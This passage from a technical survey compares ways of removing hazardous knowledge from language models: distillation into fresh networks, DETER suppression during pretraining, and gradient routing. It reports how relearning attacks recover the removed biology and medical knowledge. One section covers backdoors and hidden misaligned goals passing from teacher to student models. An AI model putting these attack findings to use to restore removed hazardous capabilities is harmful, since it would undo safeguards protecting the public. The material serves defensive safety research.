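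In the tests before retraining, one spectral version of RMU matched the reference model's overall score of 0.74. The two models were still distinguishable, because the unlearned model scored better on memorization (0.72 versus 0.64) and worse on privacy (0.85 versus 1.00). Deeb and Roger's warning applies to both results because the facts came from fine-tuning.

For knowledge from pretraining, the evidence that unlearning can match a filtered model is missing or negative. RMU clearly doesn't match one, because the filtered model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment took seven times as many steps to relearn biology as the model unlearned with RMU. The combination that Xiao and colleagues tested might do much better, but they didn't compare it with a filtered model or measure how much retraining would restore the original score. Shankar and colleagues judge that behavioral suppression is enough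 to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge must be truly forgotten because a determined attacker may have the weights. All the methods here start from weights that once held the knowledge, which is why some researchers instead train a fresh network to copy the unlearned model.

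## Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

In *distillation*, one network, the student, learns to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies commonly use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues use it to make unlearning last. Their student starts from random weights, so it has no unwanted knowledge at first and can acquire only what the teacher's outputs reveal.

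### Copying a teacher's probabilities

Ordinary training shows a model which token came next in a text. Distillation shows the student how likely the teacher thought every possible token was. The loss is usually the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

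$P(w)$ is the teacher's probability for token $w$, and $Q(w)$ is the student's. Suppose the next word can only be "tea" or "coffee", and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A student that gives each word 0.5 has a divergence of $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

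When the next word in the text is "tea", the student also learns that the teacher gave some probability to "coffee". This extra information makes distillation efficient, but it also means that a teacher can pass on more than the text contains.

### Two students of the same teacher

Many unlearning methods try to make a model's outputs resemble those of a filtered model, which Lee and colleagues call the *oracle*. To test what these methods would achieve if they fully succeeded, the researchers trained a model to copy an oracle directly, an experiment they call *oracle matching*. It isn't a practical remedy, because a developer who had the oracle would use it instead.

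In the language version, a model with about 100 million weights was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic version, a model with about 300 million weights learned all four basic operations, while its oracle learned only addition and subtraction. Each oracle was then distilled into two students, one that started from the model with the unwanted knowledge and one that started from random weights. The distillation text included material the oracle had not been trained on (Korean, or multiplication and division), so the students learned to match its outputs there too. For both students, the divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero.

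Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the students and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic data. At each of the ten learning rates they tried, the student that had started with the knowledge relearned it much faster than the oracle. The student that had started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. In a discussion of the work, Lee and colleagues mention that even the arithmetic oracle still reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division under the strongest attack.

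Both students learned from the same teacher on the same text and ended up with nearly the same outputs. They differed in their starting weights, so the first student must have kept something from those weights that its outputs did not show. This is stronger evidence of latent knowledge than the fast relearning of ordinary unlearned models. Those models imitate a filtered model imperfectly, and a better unlearning method might close the gap, whereas the first student kept the knowledge even though its outputs were already almost perfect.

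The second student's outputs matched just as well, but it had no such knowledge to recover. A close match therefore doesn't show whether a model still has the knowledge. To find out, a developer has to retrain the model or know how its weights were produced.

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, gives an explanation in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a personal account from late 2025. The weights behind a capability also serve other purposes, so training on outputs can cut the link between a Korean prompt and a Korean answer while leaving most of the underlying structure in place. Further training on Korean then only has to restore the link.

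### Replacing the oracle with an unlearned model

A real developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They produced unlearned models with gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU, and distilled each one into a randomly initialized network of the same design. They call this Unlearn-and-Distill.

Maximum entropy shows most clearly why distillation can work. It raised the model's loss on Korean text from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that assigned equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.45. So although the student was trained on plenty of Korean text during distillation, the teacher's outputs contained almost no information about which token comes next. In their post about the work, Lee and colleagues compare this to an algebra teacher who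 still knows algebra but pretends not to, so the class won't learn it.

Distillation slowed relearning for all three methods in both settings, and in some cases the student came close to the filtered model. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic. After unlearning, the RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the maximum entropy teacher. Its score on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%, compared with 80% for the maximum entropy teacher. The original model had scored about 87% on both kinds of problem. A student trained on a poorly unlearned teacher thus picks up some of the unwanted skill that remains, along with the damage to the skills it was meant to keep.

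### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random weights means paying for much of pretraining again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a version in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They call it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. After the unlearning step, it changes every weight according to

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

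$N$ is random noise like a new network's starting weights, $\beta$ scales that noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to remove. Distillation then restores the wanted abilities, with the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher.

Suppose a weight is 0.40, its noise value is −0.20 and $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\alpha$ is 0, the weight stays at 0.40 and the student is the unlearned model. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, half of the old value remains and the noise contributes −0.01, which gives 0.19. When $\alpha$ is 1, the old value is gone and the weight becomes −0.02. If $\beta$ is also 1, the student is an ordinary random network, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

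The damage affects the whole network because nobody knows which weights hold the unwanted knowledge. In the experiments, $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, use a related trick for knowledge that a model picked up in fine-tuning. They move the weights partway back to their values from before fine-tuning, instead of shrinking them toward zero, and retrain briefly on the retain data. They use the resulting model's predictions only to work out how the original model's outputs should change, then train the original model to make those changes by distillation. On TOFU's made-up facts, their method came closer than any other to matching a model that had never seen the forget data, by an average factor of 3.7 over the next best, and it stayed close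 under relearning attacks. But the model learned those facts in fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

### What resistance costs

Lee and colleagues trained UNDO models with $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. They stopped distillation once the student had recovered 95% of the teacher's wanted performance, or after one pass through the pretraining data. They measured resistance on a scale where 0% is the unlearned model and 100% is the filtered one. In the language setting, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference.

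At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance with 60–80% of the compute of retraining from scratch. This figure counts training steps and leaves out the compute used to run the teacher on the same text. One commenter on the team's post called it "brutally expensive" that getting halfway to the filtered model took about 30% of the compute of training from scratch. The team replied that the percentages are more useful for comparing noise levels than for estimating how much compute a company would need. They had expected distillation to take less compute, and suspect that the percentages were high because they had trained their original models too briefly.

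Two techniques designed to resist relearning use less compute than UNDO. One looks for weights that can shift without changing the model's outputs much, and the other adds noise to the model's internal activity. Both lost much of their effect over a 500-step relearning attack, while UNDO kept more of its effect.

UNDO also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would require a label for every document. The same commenter objected that a developer could train a classifier on that small sample and let it filter the rest. He thinks RMU already works much like such a classifier, since it produces noise on text that looks harmful and behaves normally otherwise. The team answered that unlearning lets a developer work on behavior that has already appeared and check the result before distilling the model, whereas a filter's effects can be seen only after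 training. This is an advantage for problems discovered late. But the objection is a good one for subjects a developer already knows to be dangerous, and Lee and colleagues did not compare UNDO with a filter trained on the same few labels.

### Weaker results on hazardous knowledge

The team also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a publicly released model with about 2 billion weights, using the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP. They combined it with maximum entropy and with RMU, then tested the resulting models by retraining them on several kinds of data at a range of learning rates. UNDO slowed relearning for both methods in both subjects. But it lowered scores on the general exam by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning and general ability about as well.

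The damage was the main difficulty. The table shows how well the model did on the general exam after distillation.

| $\alpha$ | General exam score |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.60 | 25% |

An $\alpha$ of 0.60 had worked well on the small models, but here it left the score at chance, so the team used 0.25. They attribute this to too little training. Gemma-2-2B's pretraining used 2 trillion tokens, and the team had the resources to distill on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that. To recover from an $\alpha$ of 0.60, the small models had needed about 20% of their pretraining data in the arithmetic setting and 35% in the language setting. If the same shares applied to Gemma-2-2B, recovery would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the team used.

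The team had no filtered version of Gemma-2-2B, so the claim that distillation can match filtering rests on models with 100 and 300 million weights. The result may depend on model size, because *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that RMU loses resistance faster than filtering does as models grow. At 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to defeat RMU as to defeat filtering that removed individual tokens from the training data. Distillation would therefore have to add more resistance to match filtering in a large model.

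### A teacher that gives the knowledge away

A teacher model can seem to have unlearned something while small differences in its probabilities still reveal it. Lee and colleagues found a case of this when they made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees. The student distilled from that model was still vulnerable to relearning, which they say would not have happened with filtered data.

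Removing the forget data from the distillation text doesn't always stop the student from learning it. The team describes a company with data centers in two places, one of which the model should forget. A harmless sentence may name only the other place. If the teacher knows both, it gives both a high probability where the name appears, and the student learns the unwanted location from a sentence that never mentions it. In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, students learned the unwanted behavior from filtered text in this way. Filtering worked with English and Korean text, which have little in common. Hazardous biology is probably closer to the stories, because it shares much of its context with ordinary biology.

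### Bad traits that pass to the student

Bruce Lee hopes that distillation could also help with a model that behaves well while hiding bad goals, because the student would learn the good behavior without the hidden goals. He based this partly on early work on subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a teacher could pass a preference for owls to a student through lists of numbers alone, and that misalignment could also spread through unrelated data. At the time, this seemed to happen only when both models came from the same base model, so a student with different starting weights would be safe.

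More recent experiments make that less certain. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on the teachers' number lists. When the student came from the same model as the teacher, it had a stronger preference than any comparison student in 97% of runs. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, this happened in 19% of runs, and the typical increase was 0.8 percentage points instead of 35.3. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as in UNDO, a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, these teachers had an open preference and had not gone through unlearning.

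*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor passes from teacher models to their students. The teachers were trained to refuse requests only when a combination of common words appeared in the prompt. The students' training data contained no examples of the backdoor. Students trained to copy the teacher's written answers to everyday requests refused at most 3% of prompts with the trigger, while those trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the same kind of requests refused between 19% and 85.5%. Training on written answers may be safer for some traits, but it doesn't protect against all of them. For example, *Imprinting* (2026) describes two teachers, one trained to accept harm to people and one to avoid it, whose students made different choices in a new scenario after learning from the teachers' answers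 to the same task questions.

The students in the first two experiments were already pretrained, so the results don't show directly what a randomly initialized network would inherit. Such a network would learn far more from its teacher, which could make leaks worse. An UNDO student with an intermediate $\alpha$ also keeps part of the teacher's weights. In either case, the developer has to unlearn the bad trait before distillation, which is impossible for a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

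### Whether removal can be both cheap and lasting

In his personal account, Bruce Lee goes further than the paper. He suspects that no method will ever robustly remove a capability from a finished model with little compute, because the structure behind the capability also supports so much else. He thinks robust removal requires enough damage to that structure, though such damage doesn't guarantee it. Consistent with this view, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that relearning attacks on WMDP biology succeeded against all the well-known unlearned models it tested, given a thorough enough search for learning rates.

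The best counterevidence is the combination of methods that Xiao and colleagues tested. It held up well under retraining without damaging the whole network or using distillation, though they did not compare it with a filtered model. Lee himself sees more promise in changing pretraining so that the unwanted knowledge never becomes part of the model's general structure.

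## Suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining

A developer can also penalize the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tested this with a method they call DETER. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because even small models learn enough of it to measure. In a model with about a billion weights, medical knowledge took about twenty times as much training to relearn after DETER as after filtering alone. This is the strongest result so far for suppression, although relearning still takes little training in absolute terms.

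### How DETER works

Glarou and Jaggi use a classifier to rank the documents in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, by medical content. They then remove the highest-ranked documents until they have taken out 20% of the text. This removes 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents removed are about something else.

Ordinary filtering stops there. DETER keeps the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5% of the original text, and uses them as negative examples. For every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it takes one step that raises the loss on these documents. In simplified form, this suppression step is the usual training update with its sign reversed and a multiplier $c$ added:

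$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta \nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

The multiplier $c$ makes the suppression steps larger, and was 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

An optimizer also keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step. Sharing the averages made suppression look stronger than it was. In one model with 224 million weights, the loss on medical papers before any attack was 25.23 above an unfiltered model's with shared averages and 8.11 above it with separate ones. But with shared averages, nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model relearned medicine sooner. Its loss on biology papers had also risen by 54.10, compared with 2.02 with separate averages.

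### Why the same step ruins a finished model

*Gradient ascent* moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss. It is the forgetting half of gradient difference, and it has a poor record on finished models. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used it alone, and the model's general ability quickly fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse and attribute it to updates that don't shrink once the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified network that if ascent keeps driving up the model's raw scores, either the weights of the last layer or their gradients grow without limit. The instability can then spread to earlier layers.

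Forget data and retain data also overlap. Medical papers contain ordinary grammar, statistics and cell biology, so training a model to be less likely to generate them weakens its knowledge of those too. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes many failures of gradient ascent to this kind of dependence. In a simple classifier, alternating ascent and descent could leave the model further from one retrained without the forget data than it was before treatment. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) calls it infeasible to derive the desired model by ascent, because ascent reverses pretraining.

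DETER uses the same crude step but follows it each time with ordinary training. That training can restore whatever knowledge and skills the remaining text draws on, such as general biology and grammar. It restores much less medical knowledge, because the filter has removed nearly all the medical documents. Glarou and Jaggi suggest a similar mechanism as a possible explanation for their results.

Two of their comparisons support this explanation. In a model with 521 million weights, they applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining, with a term that limited changes to the model's other predictions. An attacker then needed only about 5% more text than after filtering alone, while DETER raised the requirement more than thirteenfold with a similar increase in general loss. In the smallest model, DETER also worked without filtering, but it reduced general ability more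 for the same resistance. This fits the explanation, since ordinary training steps on unfiltered text keep teaching the medical knowledge that the suppression steps reduce.

The team also tried six other suppression losses, including maximum entropy, in the smallest model. None balanced resistance and general ability better than plain gradient ascent.

### Results at four model sizes

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They compared DETER with document filtering alone, token filtering and RMU. Token filtering, the method of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, replaces individual medical words with a placeholder. RMU scrambles a model's internal activity on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi applied it after pretraining, with as many medical tokens as DETER had used.

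For the attack, they fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical research archive, until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the results for the largest models. The loss columns give each model's loss before the attack minus the unfiltered model's loss, so higher numbers mean worse predictions.

| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on general questions | Loss on biology questions | Loss on medical questions | PubMed tokens to recover |
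|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

The question columns measure how improbable the correct answer is under the model. A rise of 4.09 for medicine means that the probability of each token in a correct answer fell, on average, to about a sixtieth of its former value. For biology, a rise of 0.59 means it fell to a little over half. Filtering alone causes most of that drop in biology, and DETER adds less to it than RMU or token filtering does.

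RMU's result of 0.15 million tokens reflects the combined effect of filtering and RMU, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested RMU as an alternative to filtering, and found that defeating RMU took about a third less text than defeating document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's comparison is still a fair test of what to add to a filtered model, though RMU had little medical knowledge left to hide.

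DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size. The next table divides the tokens needed for recovery by the number needed after filtering alone.

| Weights | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

Part of this growth comes from the baseline, filtering alone. Larger models were trained on more text, and the share of pretraining tokens needed to undo filtering fell from about 0.006% at the smallest size to 0.0005% at the largest. The share for DETER also fell, from about 0.017% to 0.010%. But the absolute number of tokens needed to undo DETER rose more than fivefold, while the number for filtering fell slightly.

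### Starting early or late

Glarou and Jaggi also delayed suppression until 20% or 60% of pretraining was complete. They spaced the suppression steps more closely after a late start to keep the total number the same, and adjusted the strength of each step to keep general loss about equal.

| Weights | Start | Loss on biology questions | Tokens to recover, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
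| 113 million | 0% | +1.01 | 3.05 |
| 113 million | 60% | +1.18 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 0% | +0.73 | 4.07 |
| 224 million | 60% | +0.96 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 0% | +0.70 | 13.53 |
| 521 million | 60% | +1.02 | 16.01 |

Starting suppression late gave more resistance at every model size where it was tested, which did not include the largest, but it also did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology. At 521 million weights, starting at once gave about 85% as much resistance as starting late and did noticeably less damage. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a model has to develop separate internal representations of medicine before suppression can target them, and that larger models do this earlier in training.

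### How large the barrier is

An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo DETER in the largest model, about 0.01% of the roughly 20.6 billion tokens used in pretraining. That is 200 to 400 papers, if each is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long. At 40,960 tokens per step, recovering the medical knowledge took about 51 steps after DETER, four after RMU and two or three after filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computing power, code and skill to run more. By that standard, DETER would hardly delay a determined attacker who had suitable text. Glarou and Jaggi also call the amounts small in absolute terms and claim only that DETER makes relearning harder.

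The PubMed measure may understate how much medical knowledge is still missing. When the 521-million-weight DETER model had caught up on PubMed text, its loss on medical questions was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's. The filtered model's loss on those questions was also 1.54 above when it caught up, slightly worse than before the attack. Both models had learned to predict medical prose without learning to answer the questions. Some of DETER's remaining medical deficit may be general damage, because the longer attack on it also raised its loss on general questions from 0.28 to 0.71 above the unfiltered model's.

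For the two largest models, the team continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, or about 16 million tokens at the largest size. DETER still did worse than filtering on medical text and questions, as a defender would want, but by the end token filtering did about as badly on the questions. An attacker with that much text would then get about the same medical ability from either model.

### Lacking knowledge and resisting its acquisition

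A model can be slow to learn medicine because it knows none, or because something about its weights makes medicine hard to learn. Filtering mainly causes the first. The largest filtered model's loss on PubMed text was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so it still predicted medical prose fairly well from general English and related subjects. The DETER model's loss was 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, which is too large a gap for missing knowledge alone to explain. It means the DETER model gave the correct next token about one three-thousandth of the probability the unfiltered model did.

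The high starting loss doesn't explain the slow recovery by itself, since RMU's loss started 4.05 above the unfiltered model's and most of that gap closed almost immediately. Leftover medical knowledge in the filtered model probably isn't the main explanation either. Some medical passages survive document filtering, and DETER may suppress what the model learns from them, but token filtering targets such passages directly and only doubled the text needed for recovery. Most of DETER's twentyfold gain therefore seems to come from an obstacle to learning.

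*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* shows that such an obstacle can exist without any loss of knowledge. Its method, SpecDef, enlarges parts of some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model's outputs stay the same. For example, suppose part of a network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 2. Replacing these numbers with 200 and 0.01 gives the same result, but a small change to the second number now has 200 times the effect. The *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss bends as that number changes, is 40,000 times as high. Training becomes unstable unless the learning rate is correspondingly low, and at that rate the other weights hardly change.

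A model treated this way retains all its earlier knowledge, but fine-tuning it is slow. Fast relearning is therefore stronger evidence that knowledge is present than slow relearning is that it is absent. The difference also matters for security, because an attacker has to supply missing knowledge but may be able to get around an obstacle to fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* proves that an attacker who knows enough about the defense can undo a broad class of these obstacles, using resources proportional to the model's size.

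It is unknown whether that proof applies to DETER. Glarou and Jaggi do not determine why relearning is slow, and propose examining the models' internal representations to see whether the models differ in leftover knowledge or in how they organize it. They tried a wide range of learning rates and warm-up periods in their attacks, but always trained on PubMed text. Fine-tuning a DETER model on unrelated text first would be informative, since ten unrelated examples undid most of RMU's effect in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues.

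### From knowledge to behavior

Glarou and Jaggi limit their method to capabilities that a model can acquire only from data in a particular domain. Medicine fits reasonably well, but test tampering does not, because a coding model can discover it by trial and error. Tampering also consists of ordinary code, which the model would keep learning from the rest of pretraining. DETER acts on documents chosen in advance, whereas a reward penalty at least acts on the model's own attempts.

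Evidence from pretraining on harmful text also suggests that tendencies need different treatment. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They trained some models only on safe text. For others, they added harmful material rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals, either from the beginning or after 20% or 60% of training. With ordinary sampling, the models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue harmful requests, and those given the added material partway through training were the least likely.

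Removing a subject can nevertheless make behavior on that subject easier to control. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained without medical words learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. According to the paper, this is because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones.

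## Confining knowledge to removable parts during pretraining

Filtering and DETER both depend on a classifier to find the unwanted text, and classifiers make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology text that O'Brien and colleagues built. At a setting that caught 98% of the hazardous text, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and filtering with it removed more than 8% of the training data. A less sensitive setting would keep more harmless text but miss more hazardous text, which the model would then learn from.

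Confinement lets the model train on all the text. The weights reserved for flagged text may also store much of what the model learns from hazardous text that the classifier missed. If so, deleting those weights after training removes more hazardous knowledge than filtering would have.

### Expand, route, ablate

Turner, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in October 2024. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing adds a mask, chosen by the example's label, that blocks or weakens some of those changes. The team's code applies it to a layer's activity, $a$:

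$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

Here $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$, but the training software treats it as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the mask $m$ doesn't affect the model's prediction, but it multiplies the gradient that flows back through the layer. The example updates the weights that produce $a$ as usual when $m$ is 1, and doesn't update them through this layer when $m$ is 0.

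To remove a capability, the team first *expanded* some layers of a new network with extra neurons. During pretraining, they *routed* the forget data by lowering the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected tokens, sometimes to below zero, so that most of the learning happened in the extra neurons. After training, they *ablated* the extra neurons, then fine-tuned the model very briefly on retain data to repair the disruption this caused.

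Turner and colleagues first tested this on a model with 28 million weights that learned to write children's stories. The forget data was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They labeled only some of these stories and treated the unlabeled ones as retain data. Whenever labels were missing, the routed model was worse at forest stories than a filtered model, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method, and routing was no more robust than RMU once the team corrected for general damage. That damage was large and grew with the amount of text they routed.

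In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but raised it even more on ordinary web text, by 1.94. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and 20 steps on two virology passages, after which the loss was still above its original value by 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text.

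A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post about the work objected that retraining on two passages, repeated ten times, is much weaker than retraining on varied web text. The team agreed and retrained the model on its original mix of training data instead. The loss on web text returned almost to its old value, but the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its old value, so the effect was real but small.

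### Absorption

Routing 20 tokens also made the model worse at predicting the other tokens in virology text. In another experiment, the team routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Turner and colleagues call this effect *absorption* and propose this explanation. Routing some examples creates useful features in the chosen part of the network. Those features then help the model predict related unlabeled text. Because the predictions are already good, training does little to make the rest of the network learn the same thing.

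The same calculation applies here as in corrective training. Suppose the model is trained on an unlabeled virology passage, and the designated neurons help it give the correct next token a probability of 0.9. The push toward that token is proportional to $1-p$, which is only 0.1. If those neurons were switched off and the probability fell to 0.2, $1-p$ would be 0.8. The push would be eight times as strong, and the other weights would have to learn the virology.

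This also explains why an older method failed the children's story test. DEMix trains a separate expert network for each kind of text and uses only one at a time. On unlabeled forest stories, only the retain expert was active, so it learned about forests. Deleting the forget expert therefore removed the forest knowledge only when every forest story was labeled.

Nardo (2025) also argues in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that a model has no pressure to store a second copy of dangerous knowledge if it can always draw on the designated part. A commenter replied that the case for the method seems to depend mainly on this claim. If it is wrong, the rest of the network learns from missed documents as it would after filtering, and the developer gains nothing from using a more complicated method.

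### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small share of the weights in every layer, called forget weights, for the unwanted knowledge. All other weights are called retain weights. The developer sorts the training text into three groups, and different rules apply to each.

| Training text | Weights that take part in the prediction | Weights the update can change |
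|---|---|---|
| Labeled as forget data | All | Forget weights only |
| Unlabeled | All | All |
| Labeled as retain data | Retain weights only | Retain weights only |

The model can use the whole network on forget text, so the forget weights can build on general language skills and need to store only what is specific to the subject. The rule for retain text trains the model to work without the forget weights, so deleting them later is less disruptive. The method depends on absorption in the middle row, where nothing directs the updates.

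The original method blocked gradients as they flowed back through a layer's activity, which also distorted the gradients of earlier layers. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. It also prevents forget text from changing the weights that carry each block's output onward, which the original method allowed. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, the original method's final losses were about equal to those of a filtered model 20% of the way through its training.

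### Measuring leakage

To see how much missed text teaches the retain weights, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. They left part of the Spanish unlabeled, deleted the forget weights after training, and measured the loss on Spanish. They then asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need, on top of all the English text, to reach the same loss. *Leakage* is the ratio

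$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The model had the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from every token the filter misses.

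In the largest of these models, which had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Leakage was higher in the smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million weights. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM will work better in larger models, but the range of sizes tested is narrow and far below the size of commercial models.

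The leakage figures may also be too low. After ablation, a model can give the relevant tokens extremely low probabilities that a simple adjustment to its output scores would correct. The team made this adjustment in its other experiments but not in this one. A high loss on Spanish could therefore be partly due to this superficial fault rather than a lack of knowledge.

The gradients provide more direct evidence for absorption. Shilov and colleagues took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, showed it new stories without masking, and measured how strongly each story would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish stories would mainly change the forget weights, and English stories the retain weights.

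However, the retain weights received updates of similar size from both languages, with those from Spanish only slightly smaller. If only size mattered, the weights should have learned more from the missed Spanish text than the leakage figures suggest. The team thinks the direction of the updates also matters and leaves that question to future work.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which classified 3.7% of the text as biology. The team labeled a random tenth of the remaining text as retain data and left the rest unlabeled, including any biology in articles on other topics. In each layer, the forget weights were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons.

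They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which probably contain much of the stray biology. They then fine-tuned each model on an even mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an untreated model. The last column shows how much biology text this took, compared with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data.

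| Treatment | Steps | Biology tokens | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

After SGTM or filtering, a model needed about two-thirds as much biology text to catch up with the untreated model as the untreated model's entire pretraining had included, which is close to learning the subject again. After RMU, less than a tenth of the pretraining amount was enough. The absolute amounts depend heavily on the subject and the attack, but in the table SGTM does about as well as the strict filter.

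SGTM's final loss on general text was slightly higher than that of the filtered models, so general damage to the model could have caused its slow relearning. When the team compared it with filtered models stopped early, SGTM took about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered model and kept a lead over the strictly filtered one for only about the first 100 steps.

At first, SGTM's loss on biology also fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The check therefore supports the claim that SGTM is about as durable as filtering, but not that it is more durable.

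SGTM's advantage was that it kept more other knowledge for the same reduction in biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues express each model's final loss as a compute penalty, which is how much an untreated model's training compute would have to be cut to give the same loss.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
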